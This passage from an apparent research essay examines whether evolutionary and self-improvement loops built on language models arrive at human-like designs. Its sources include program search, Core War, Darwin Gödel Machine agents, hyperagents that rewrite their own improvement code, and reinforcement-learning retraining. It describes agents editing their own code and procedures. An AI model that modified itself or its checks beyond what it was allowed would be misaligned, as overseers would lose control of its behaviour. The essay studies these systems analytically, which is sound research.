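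So on many of these problems, picking the best of the model's ordinary proposals worked about as well as repeated selection. This suggests that what the model tends to propose largely determined the scores. The evidence is far from conclusive, because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and every method reached the same value on two of the nine problems. Feedback mattered more in machine-learning competitions, where independent sampling matched a purpose-built search system on only two of ten.

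Ordinary proposals can fall far short on the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere at once. In 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, a new record. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often write out an answer directly and, at least at first, don't extend known constructions. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so finding the better answer was unlikely for a language model but possible.

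Changing the problem's formulation could matter more than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem by hand so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

Prompts can also carry human ideas into the search. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best bound in three of three runs when its prompt included expert hints, including advice from the mathematical literature, and in one of three runs without them. Six runs are too few to measure the effect. So when a search ends with a human-like design, the model's training is only one possible source of the resemblance.

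### Changing the proposer

To isolate the effect of human training, an experiment needs a proposer that never had any. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) come close in *ELMER*, which compares a language model with a hand-designed procedure that makes random edits to trading programs. The model, a version of Qwen3-8B they trained for the task, edited English descriptions of the programs and then translated the edited descriptions into code.

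In 36 matched pairs of runs, each with 1,000 tests, the language model found good programs sooner than the random procedure did. Programs were scored by their Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's returns with how much they fluctuate. Averaged over the whole run, the best score so far was about 0.75 for the model and 0.57 for the random procedure. The chosen programs did much worse on later market data, averaging 0.45 and 0.35 respectively, so selection had kept many that only suited the data they were tested on.

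But the model's lead can't be credited to its training on human text. Siper and colleagues measured the effects of edits made by the same random procedure, then trained the model on those edits. Without that training, the model averaged below zero and did far worse than the random procedure. The model is small and had probably never seen the specialised language the trading programs use, so a stronger one might do better. The study compared the speed of the two searches but didn't measure how human-like their final programs were, so we can't tell whether the model's search led to more human-like ones.

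*ELMER* shows that training can change a proposal bias. Siper and colleagues taught the model to make small, medium or large changes, measured by how much the program's trading changed. Tuning made up 86% of its edits when they asked for a small change and under 1% when they asked for a large one. A version that had learned the words "low", "medium" and "high" without the measured effects made nearly the same mix of edits whichever word they used.

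Two other studies used Core War, a game in which short programs share a simulated memory and try to make one another crash. Players write the programs in Redcode, a simple language that is rare in models' training data. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini evolve programs over many rounds, with each new program facing the winners of earlier rounds. They did 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written program.

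Selection produced much better programs than the model's first attempts. Programs the model wrote without any search beat 1.7% of 294 human-written programs on average. After 1,000 steps of evolution against a single opponent, an evolved program beat or tied with about 28% of them.

Over the rounds, programs from separate runs came to behave more alike, as measured by their results against 317 human-written opponents, but their code didn't become more similar. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to selection, which acts on what a program does rather than how it is written. If the model had steadily pulled programs toward standard code, the code should have converged too.

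That is some evidence against a strong pull, but the measure is crude. It compares embeddings of the source code, which can reflect names and comments as well as structure. The model's code may also have been narrow from the first round. The convergence in behaviour was weak too, and visible only across many runs. Kumar and colleagues did not test a random proposer, so the shared behaviour could come from the game or from the model. One evolved program they highlight copies itself around the memory and bombs its opponents, both established Core War strategies.

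In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) changed the proposer in the same game. They divided the possible behaviours into a grid and counted how many cells each search filled. One condition used a single searcher, and each of the other two used four that exchanged their best programs after each round. The total number of proposals was nearly the same in all three conditions.

| Proposer | Cells filled | Total score across cells |
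|---|---|---|
| One model, one searcher | 63.0% | 20.5 |
| One model, four searchers | 59.0% | 29.9 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.9 |

The mixture apparently did better because each model had gaps that the others could fill. When the searchers used different models, 42% to 48% of the programs they received from one another filled a cell that was empty in their own grid, compared with 9% to 35% when they all used the same model.

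This is good evidence that the proposer affects what a search finds within a fixed budget, but weaker evidence of where a longer search would end, because a single model might fill its gaps if it made more proposals. Donaghy and Rastogi also don't say how many runs they made or how many cells each model filled, so one unusually varied model could account for part of the gain.

By contrast, Jangra and Muresan found that combining 24 models added little variety on contest problems. Models may have fewer biases in common when writing Redcode than when writing languages they handle well. All four models learned from human text, so the comparison includes no proposer that didn't.

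### How unfamiliar are the discoveries?

Mathematics offers different evidence, because specialists can judge whether a result resembles earlier work. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and found a better one in several.

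In these experiments, AlphaEvolve usually wrote search procedures instead of answers. Each procedure had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and could try millions of candidates. The model's bias affects which procedures it writes, but the objects they find needn't resemble anything in its training data, even if the model proposes only a narrow range of procedures.

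Even so, Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve was mostly good at recombining existing ideas. It did best on constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had yet spent the time to find "the right combination of standard ideas". They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

Their work on Kakeya sets fits that judgement. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. In a four-dimensional version of the problem, AlphaEvolve found a set that may be slightly smaller than the best one known. It was identical to a published construction except in one three-dimensional part, where the two were still fairly similar. The team hadn't given AlphaEvolve that publication, though the model may have seen it in training.

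For a related problem, about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve produced a less familiar construction. It used complicated surfaces that another Google system, Deep Think, struggled to analyse. Starting from this set, the mathematicians simplified the surfaces by hand, added ideas from probability, and got a better construction than either AlphaEvolve's or the previous best.

In a two-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve at first failed to match the best known sets. The team then told it that sets of that size were possible, without saying how to build one. It immediately found much better sets, and eventually several different constructions of that size. The model could have proposed those designs from the start, but was unlikely to do so until the team gave it a target size.

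Georgiev and colleagues also found that using only the strongest model sometimes gave worse results than occasionally adding a cheaper one. They suggest that the cheaper model's ideas, though generally worse, added variety.

These judgements concern the models of 2025, and AI systems have since proved much harder results. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026, with a proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. The long-standing conjecture was that the exponent is 2.

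A surprising answer can still come from a familiar method. In October, Shpilka (2026) explained the faster algorithm to other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. People can evidently follow the algorithm, but that doesn't settle whether its ideas were standard.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is much harder to judge. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it came with no paper for people to read. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

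A proof can be too long to read and still consist mainly of familiar steps. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. He later called that a joke and admitted to making the proof long on purpose. The real figure is about 60,000 pages, and he suspects most of them are unnecessary.

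None of this shows whether the proofs of autumn 2026 recombined human ideas or departed from them. The Riemann proof could be especially informative because Lean accepts any valid argument, however strange, so the test didn't favour human-like reasoning. If specialists find such reasoning in the proof, it must have come from Claude's training, Alpöge's guidance or the mathematics itself.

To find out, specialists will have to extract the main ideas from the original proof and compare them with earlier work. They would need the original because an exposition puts an argument into terms its readers already know. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao wants mathematicians to put more effort into giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". The right proof may look much more human than the one the AI found.

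## Do agents that rewrite their own code arrive at human-like designs?

Zhang and colleagues published the code changes that led to their best Darwin Gödel Machine agents, so we can compare each change with what people had already built. Nearly all the changes had human precedents. But the models that proposed them were only one of several human influences on the self-improvement loop, and some of the others are visible in the code.

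### How the loop chose its changes

Two frozen language models worked together to propose variants. After an agent failed a task, OpenAI's o1 read the agent's code, a log of the attempt, the agent's answer and the test results. It then wrote up one improvement as a GitHub issue, the format programmers use to report bugs and request features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), running inside the agent, then made the change.

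The researchers asked o1 for improvements that would help with any codebase, gave "better or new tools" as an example, and advised against workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool. Some of the bias in the proposals therefore came from the prompt rather than from either model's training.

The loop picked parents from the archive at random, but not with equal chances. If an agent solves a fraction α of its test tasks and already has n working offspring, its weight is

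w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% and has three working offspring gets a weight of 0.125. One that solves 20% and has none gets about 0.047, so in a choice between the two, the loop would pick the weaker agent about 27% of the time. The best lineage needed the loop to sometimes pick weaker agents, because it twice passed through a version that scored lower than its parent.

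After 80 proposals, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. SWE-bench consists of real issues from open-source Python projects, and the projects' own tests check each fix. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Without the archive, the SWE-bench run reached only 23%. With the archive but with the original agent making every change, it reached 39%. An agent's scaffold evidently affects how useful its proposals are, although each figure seems to come from a single run.

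### What the best agents changed

Six changes led to the best SWE-bench agent and four to the best Polyglot agent, so these lineages were about as short as those Pelleriti and colleagues found in program search.

Besides Anthropic's text editor, most of the precedents come from three human-built systems. Aider is a coding assistant that has been in development since 2023. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, has an agent write down why an attempt failed and read its notes before trying again. Agentless, which Xia and colleagues published in 2024, generates many candidate fixes and uses tests to choose among them.

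| Change | Benchmark | Human precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a fix that is empty or edits only test files, then retry | SWE-bench | Retrying was common, but the rule about test files has no obvious precedent |
| View a chosen range of lines | Both | Anthropic's editor |
| Replace an exact string that occurs only once | Both | Anthropic's editor |
| Insert text at a line, undo the last edit | Polyglot | Anthropic's editor |
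| Correct where inserted text goes | Polyglot | Anthropic's editor |
| Summarise older messages when the conversation gets too long | SWE-bench | Aider |
| Produce several fixes, test them and keep the best | Both | Agentless |
| Show the agent its earlier attempts and their results | Both | Reflexion |
| Turn test output into counts, error lists and advice | Polyglot | Ordinary test-reporting software |

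The final agent also performed about as well as a human-built one. It solved 50% of a set of 200 tasks, while OpenHands, an open-source agent using the same Claude model, solved 51% of them. Anthropic scored 49% on the full benchmark using that model with a short prompt, a tool for running commands and its own editor. The evolved lineage had already reached 40.5% when its third change added string replacement. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from bringing a weak editor up to an existing standard.

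The starting code made that easier, because its description of the editor included a warning that the editor didn't support partial edits or viewing. This gave any proposer a strong hint about what to add.

The change that produced several fixes and kept the best also used parts that people had left in place. The starting code for SWE-bench already imported functions for scoring test reports and breaking ties between solutions, but the agent's main routine didn't use them until the language model connected them.

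The Polyglot editor is harder to explain this way. One change added the commands `str_replace`, `insert` and `undo_edit`. Together with `view` and `create`, which the editor had from the start, these are all the commands that Willison (2025) lists for Anthropic's editor in *13th March 2025*. The parameters `insert_line` and `new_str` also match Anthropic's documentation.

At first, the evolved `insert` command put new text before the line the agent specified. A later change put it after that line, as Anthropic's editor does. Anthropic's editor accepts line 0 to insert text at the top of a file, but the evolved command rejected 0, so after the change the agent could no longer insert text there. The change looks like an imperfect copy of a known design, and it's hard to see why it would improve test results.

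OpenAI's o3-mini ran the agents during the Polyglot tests, so Claude's familiarity with Anthropic's editor could hardly have raised those scores. The names and the `insert` convention are therefore the best evidence of proposal bias in the two lineages, but they concern details that made little difference to performance.

Even the names may not have come only from Claude. In the SWE-bench lineage, o1's plan already included `str_replace`, `old_str` and `new_str`. (Zhang and colleagues seem to have printed this plan under the heading for a different agent.) o1 may have taken the names from logs in which Claude tried commands it had learned, but the published examples don't show whether it did.

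### A rival editor

In another branch of the SWE-bench run, the agent got a different editor, which could change a file by line number or replace every occurrence of a piece of text. The proposer could evidently produce something other than Anthropic's design, but this agent scored 23.3%, compared with 40.5% for the one with Anthropic's exact string replacement.

This is weak evidence that the rival design was worse. Its code rejected any edit that changed too much of the first or last three lines of a file, so it would have blocked some good edits. The agent also lacked the line-range viewing that the more successful branch already had. A better version of the same idea might have done well. The idea also wasn't especially unfamiliar, since some human-built agents had edited files by line number.

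Anthropic's engineers had also compared several ways of editing files and found string replacement the most reliable. This supports the view that string replacement suits the task, whoever proposes it. But they ran the comparison with the same Claude model. If that model's training included similar editors, it could have influenced both which editor the model proposed and which it used best. Human-like designs would then have an advantage in the selection step too.

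### Letting the agent edit the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent couldn't change o1's instructions for finding improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that part editable. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including its own code. The meta agent's first instruction was only to modify any part of the codebase, with no suggestion about tools.

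The starting hyperagent already had an editor with all five of Anthropic's commands, so these runs can't show whether a model would reinvent that editor. The system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

The researchers also tested it on two tasks outside ordinary coding. In one, the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted AI papers. In the other, it wrote reward functions, which score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The table gives median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each.

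| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent makes every change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Editable meta agent, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Human-built baseline | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Making the procedure editable clearly helped compared with keeping the original meta agent, but the zero scores exaggerate the difference. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right format. The advantage over the version with human-adapted instructions wasn't statistically significant.

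The hyperagents adopted what look like ordinary research habits, and a human research team could have made any of the same changes. They wrote code to record scores and compare recent averages with older ones, and they developed checklists and explicit decision rules for judging papers. They also kept notes on what had worked. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that an earlier version was accurate but rejected too many papers, and proposed combining it with a more balanced version.

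The robot task shows that the procedure can affect which solutions agents find, as well as how fast they improve. The final test was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible. A reward based directly on height teaches the robot to stand tall, although it would get higher by crouching and jumping. Agents from the editable system almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, while agents from the human-adapted system often got stuck on standing. This resembles a population stuck on a lower peak, though a longer run might have escaped.

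*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems of this kind as "fully open-ended", which is too strong. In the main experiments, the hyperagent couldn't change its language model, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing parents. It can therefore redirect the model's bias by editing its own procedure, but it can't replace the model that the bias comes from.

### Do the designs work with other models?

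A design that exploited one model's quirks should lose its advantage when a different model runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). It scored 33.0% with o3-mini, compared with 23.0% for the starting agent, and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

The Polyglot agent transferred much less well. It had evolved with o3-mini running the tests, and when either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini, it beat the starting agent by only 1.2 or 1.3 percentage points, or about three extra tasks out of 225. The Polyglot results barely support the conclusion that the improvements generalise, although Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence for it.

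Two later papers also report transfer. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, chose parents by how well their descendants performed. They evolved an agent with GPT-5 mini and then ran it with GPT-5 on a different set of SWE-bench tasks, where it matched the best officially checked human-built agents.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let separate lineages of agents learn from one another's attempts. They report that the gains carried over between GPT and Claude models, and attribute them to workflow and tool changes that didn't depend on a particular model.

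Good transfer suggests that a test rewarded something generally useful. It doesn't show that the design would suit a model with no human training, because all these models learned from human text and code and may be good at using the same tools. The experiments also switched models only after the agent was designed, so they can't show whether a different proposer would have arrived at the same design.

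### Similar designs without a human-trained proposer

Searches that don't use a language model can show which human techniques the task itself favours. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved programs that learn to classify small images. The programs started as three empty functions, for setup, prediction and learning.

Random mutations inserted or deleted instructions, changed their inputs, or rewrote a whole function. The available instructions were basic mathematical operations, with no ready-made neural networks or method for training them. In each round, the search copied and mutated the best program from a random sample, then discarded the oldest program in the population.

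The search rediscovered linear models and then two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors. It also found ways to normalise those steps and average the network's weights over time, both of which people already used. When training data were scarce, it added random noise inside the network, much like the standard technique of dropout. When training time was short, it made the steps smaller as training went on, which is also common practice.

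Some of the evolved designs looked unfamiliar. When the task had ten kinds of image instead of two, many programs set the learning rate from the average of the network's weights. The researchers couldn't explain why programs evolved to do this.

People still influenced the search by choosing the three functions and the list of operations. They also interpreted the evolved code, and they may have noticed familiar techniques more easily than strange ones. But the variants came from random mutation rather than a model trained on human code, so bias from such training can't explain the similarities.

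*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) went further. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the rule by which agents learn, instead of writing that rule themselves. The network took in an agent's recent experience and set targets for the agent's actions and predictions. The researchers adjusted the network so that agents using it would earn more reward across many games. The resulting rule outperformed the best human-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also worked in games it had not been trained on.

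The learned rule reproduced bootstrapping, a central human idea in which an agent corrects a prediction using its own later predictions. But it gave some of those predictions an unusual meaning. The researchers had left several of the agent's outputs undefined, and the rule used them to carry information about large upcoming rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be. Standard estimates of future reward lacked some of this information.

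The researchers also helped this search by designing the general form of the rule and supplying a conventional estimate of each action's value. So the result isn't an independent reinvention of reinforcement learning, although it does depart from standard practice.

These two projects show that a broad resemblance to human designs is weak evidence of proposal bias. Other kinds of search reached several of the same techniques, presumably because those techniques solve problems that any learner faces.

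Learning algorithms may be a special case, however, because mathematics strongly limits which ones work. An agent's scaffold (its tools and workflow) could take many workable forms, so human habits might matter more there. A random proposer would be a poor test of this, because random changes to a large Python program nearly always break it.

### Changing only the proposer

To isolate the proposer's effect on self-modifying agents, a study would change only the model that proposes code changes. It would keep the same starting agent, tasks, number of proposals, rule for choosing parents, and model that runs the agents during tests. The comparisons in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents studies don't do this. Donaghy and Rastogi varied the models that wrote Core War programs, but those programs didn't write their own successors.

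In the Polyglot version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude wrote the changes and o3-mini ran the agents. Researchers could therefore vary the proposer by replacing Claude and o1 with other models while keeping o3-mini for the tests. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $5 on Polyglot and $350 on SWE-bench. A full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, so ten runs with each of four proposers would cost about $880,000.

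Researchers would also need to remove unused functions and any notice that points to a missing feature from the starting code, and give the existing commands unfamiliar names. If `str_replace` and `undo_edit` still reappeared, the proposer's training would be the likely source.

An especially useful test would be to have changes proposed by a capable model trained only on code from before people built language-model agents. If its agents also began to summarise long conversations and choose among several tested fixes, that would be evidence that the task explains these designs. Different but equally good workflows would be much stronger evidence of proposal bias than any resemblance to human designs in the existing lineages.

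Weng and colleagues switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 20 of the 30 rounds on SWE-bench. The new model both wrote the code changes and ran the agents, so the switch can't isolate the effect of the model that proposes changes.

The closest experiment is in Hyperagents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared the original meta agent with ones that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks. They used each to improve an agent that grades solutions to hard math problems, a task new to the meta agents. Each meta agent started with the same task agent, ran for 50 rounds, and could not itself change. The original typically produced no improvement, while the evolved ones raised the test score by 0.62.

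In a longer test of 200 rounds, the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves. Runs starting from the original hyperagent reached a median score of 0.61, and runs starting from evolved hyperagents reached 0.64, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The evolved hyperagents' large early advantage had almost disappeared, as one would expect if a better procedure mainly made the search faster.

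However, the two groups may have reached similar scores with different designs. The experiment also changed only the code and instructions around a frozen, human-trained language model, so it can't show whether the bias in the model's weights would fade over 200 rounds too.

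## What happens to the bias when the proposer is retrained on what was selected?

Retraining a proposer on the variants that selection kept can change its bias. The bias may weaken or grow, depending on which kinds of variants score well on the test and how the training works.

### From 1% to a majority in seven rounds

Suppose 1% of proposals are of an unfamiliar kind, and the loop keeps these twice as often as familiar ones. With a frozen proposer, about 2% of the changes kept in every round are unfamiliar. Now suppose the loop retrains the proposer after each round, so that its next proposals have the same mix as the changes just kept. The odds of an unfamiliar proposal start at 1 to 99 and double every round. Unfamiliar proposals become the majority after seven rounds, at 56%, and reach 91% after ten.

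In the origin-fixation model, a variant's advantage multiplies its odds only once. Retraining carries the result of each round into the next, so the advantage compounds, as it does in a population that already contains both variants.

Even an unfamiliar kind of change that starts as one proposal in a million would make up more than half of proposals within 20 rounds, provided the loop generated enough proposals to include it. Retraining can't amplify a kind of change it has no examples of, and even a kind that makes up 1% of proposals will often be missing from a round of 100. If the proposer copied the mix of kept changes exactly, one such round would eliminate that kind for good, much as a small population can lose a helpful mutation by chance. A real model would probably still have some chance of proposing it.

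By the same arithmetic, unfamiliar changes become rarer when familiar ones pass the test more often. If the loop keeps familiar changes twice as often as unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar share falls from 1% to less than 0.01% in seven rounds. Retraining also makes the model propose more of whatever worked earlier, which may be a mistake once the best changes of that kind are used up, as in the bacteria that seemed to benefit from a reversed mutation bias.

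### What a penalty for change preserves

Developers often retrain language models with reinforcement learning, and some add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. If π_ref(x) is the original model's probability of proposing x, r(x) is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

π\*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/λ)

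The original model's bias remains as a factor in the retrained model's odds. Suppose the original model proposes familiar changes 100 times as often as unfamiliar ones, but unfamiliar ones earn 1 more unit of reward. Retraining then multiplies the odds of an unfamiliar change by e^(1/λ). With λ = 0.5, this is about 7.4, and familiar changes still lead by 13.5 to 1. With λ = 0.1, it is about 22,000, and unfamiliar changes lead by 220 to 1.

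The two kinds are equally common when λ is about 0.22. If the original bias were a million to one, λ would have to be about 0.07. So making the penalty about three times weaker is enough to offset a bias 10,000 times stronger, as long as the test gives the unfamiliar change a higher reward.

If both kinds earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 whatever λ is. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove this for tests that only pass or fail an answer. The ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Retraining a proposer with such a test would therefore not shift it towards an unfamiliar design that works only as well as the usual one.

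Some training methods periodically replace the original model in the formula with the latest version. In the example with λ = 0.5, each replacement followed by full training would divide the odds by another 7.4. The odds in favour of familiar changes would start at 100 to 1 and fall to 13.5 to 1, then 1.8 to 1. After the third round, unfamiliar changes would be favoured by about 4 to 1. A penalty measured from a periodically updated model therefore slows the loss of a bias but doesn't prevent it.

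### Learning from a predecessor's output

Cognitive scientists have studied a similar process, called iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns a language or rule from examples produced by the previous person. In 2007 Griffiths and Kalish proved that if the learners reason by Bayes' rule, the chain converges to their shared prior, the beliefs they held before seeing any examples.

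Suppose learners must choose between rule A and rule B, and their prior gives A a 90% chance. Rule A produces the example "a" 80% of the time and "b" otherwise, while rule B does the reverse. Each learner sees one example, picks each rule with the probability that Bayes' theorem gives it, and produces one example for the next learner. If the chain starts with someone who uses B, the next learner has a 75% chance of picking A. That chance rises to 87% for the second learner and 90% for the third, then stays there. More examples per learner would slow the convergence, but the chance of picking A would still settle at 90%.

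In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) analyse learners that always choose the most probable rule. In the example above, every such learner would choose A, so a 90% leaning would become a certainty. The researchers also add a selection step that excludes some rules, and prove that a long enough chain settles on a rule that the prior favours, at least locally, among those that selection allows.

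They tested this with language models that had to infer which of five objects switched on a light. To create a bias, they named one object "screen" and told the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. The eight starting examples fit the screen being "off" and another answer equally well, so checking answers against them couldn't remove the bias.

Without any checking, the final rules from one version of GPT-3.5 explained an average of 4.8 of the eight examples, and 70% of the rules listed the screen as "off". When a program checked each rule against the examples and reported the errors, the average rose to 7.7 and the share listing "off" rose to 80%. For a newer version of GPT-3.5, the average rose from 5.6 to 7.4 and the share from 80% to 100%. Selection made the rules more accurate but left the bias in place where the examples gave no reason to reject it.

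In that experiment, each model only read its predecessor's examples, so the weights didn't change. Ren and colleagues also retrained Llama 2 7B on its own answers, with another language model as the judge, ranking them by helpfulness. The answers grew longer from round to round, and telling the judge to prefer concise answers limited the growth. They interpret this as the trained model's bias growing, but the judge may have preferred long answers too, in which case selection could account for much of the increase in length.

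Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied retraining without a task. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write 50,000 passages, trained on those passages, and repeated this for ten generations. They retrained the original model each time, so every generation started with the same prior. A loop that keeps training its latest model could move further, because its prior changes too.

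Rare sentence constructions disappeared first. In Llama 2's text, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. The model also increasingly gave irregular verbs regular endings, writing "wringed" instead of "wrung". On a scale of verb regularity, human text averaged 0.61, while the model's text rose from 0.62 to 0.87.

So retraining can strengthen a tendency the proposer learned from human text until its output looks less human. In code, for example, the proposer might use a popular technique everywhere, even where no engineer would.

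Selection reduced this drift. When Guo and colleagues kept only the 70% of passages that another model judged most informative and coherent, the verb score reached only 0.71. That is still above the human average, perhaps because a passage containing "wringed" conveys its meaning clearly. They also measured how consistently the form of sentences matched their meaning. This score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 without filtering, but rose to 0.48 with the quality filter. Keeping a random 70% gave no detectable protection, with the score falling to 0.33.

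### Does reinforcement learning reach beyond the original model?

Researchers disagree most about retraining on tasks with automatic checks, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The dispute is whether this gives the model new ways to solve problems or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

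The usual measure of a model's support is pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. It is a rough measure. A high score shows that the model is reliable when k is one, and at least that correct solutions are within its practical reach when k is in the hundreds.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. With 128 attempts at each Minerva mathematics problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of them before training than after. In another run, the score with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while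 the score with 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and his co-authors read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set that the models could solve. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could plausibly have written them.

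A penalty for departing from the original model doesn't explain the narrowing either, because the narrowing also occurred without one. Adding a small penalty, which one would expect to preserve the original model's range, made the score with 128 attempts much lower. Pass@k can't fall under the ideal update that Wu and colleagues analysed, so the loss must come from how training works in practice. Chance may play a part, because training can miss rare successes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts include a success only 8% of the time, and 32 attempts do so 28% of the time. Increasing the number of training attempts from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the original model still scored higher when both were tested with enough attempts.

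ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, challenged the conclusion that training can't enable a model to solve problems that were previously beyond it. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and reported that it solved problems the original couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. They argued that the pattern Yue and colleagues found was limited to areas where the original model was already well trained.

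Wu and colleagues then tested ProRL's models question by question, with up to 8,192 attempts on mathematics problems and 16,384 on some puzzles. They first corrected for formatting, because ProRL's model had trained on the same collection of puzzles and had learned the expected answer format, while the original model often gave correct answers in a form that the checker rejected. The effects of training varied, as their results on three kinds of puzzle show.

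| Puzzle | One attempt, original / ProRL | Many attempts, original / ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% / 96% | 100% / 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Transforming a row of digits | 1% / 4% | 57% / 68% (2,048 attempts) |
| Counting legs | 4% / 28% | 40% / 30% (1,024 attempts) |

Across all the benchmarks, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 questions that the original didn't, but failed 175 that the original solved. Every other model in the main comparison by Wu and colleagues also lost more questions than it gained.

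The raw counts exaggerate the imbalance, because the original model had solved 2,563 questions and failed on only 841. The trained model failed on about 7% of the questions the original had solved and solved about 6% of those the original had failed on. Sampling luck would produce some gains and losses even between two copies of the same model, though it wouldn't favour losses so consistently. A model that fails a question in all 8,192 attempts may also still be able to solve it, since that result is compatible with a success rate of about 0.04%.

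Evidence from longer training doesn't clearly support ProRL's side. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, which presents a later method, reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and that the model sometimes got worse. Wu and colleagues saw early gains disappear in a separate training run. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 on one set of olympiad problems. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

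### New solutions from familiar steps

In 2026 several studies looked more closely at how a model could learn a solution it had never produced. This is difficult because a common form of reinforcement learning scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters in the usual way, and their average score with 256 attempts fell by 0.5 percentage points.

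Then, in each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems just beyond each model's reach, trained the model on a few solutions written by a teacher model, and resumed reinforcement learning. The average score with 256 attempts ended 9.8 points above that of the original models. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve. But the new methods came from the teacher, so a self-improvement loop that used a teacher trained on human text would probably import more human methods.

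A model can also learn to solve harder problems without a teacher if it learns on easier ones first. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to shorten strings of letters with fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b", a task where they could check every step. The model first learned from computer-generated examples that applied one rule at a time. In the reinforcement learning stage, it earned a reward only if it reduced a longer string to the right letter. Solving the hardest strings one rule at a time would have exceeded the output limit, so the model could solve them only by finding valid shortcuts.

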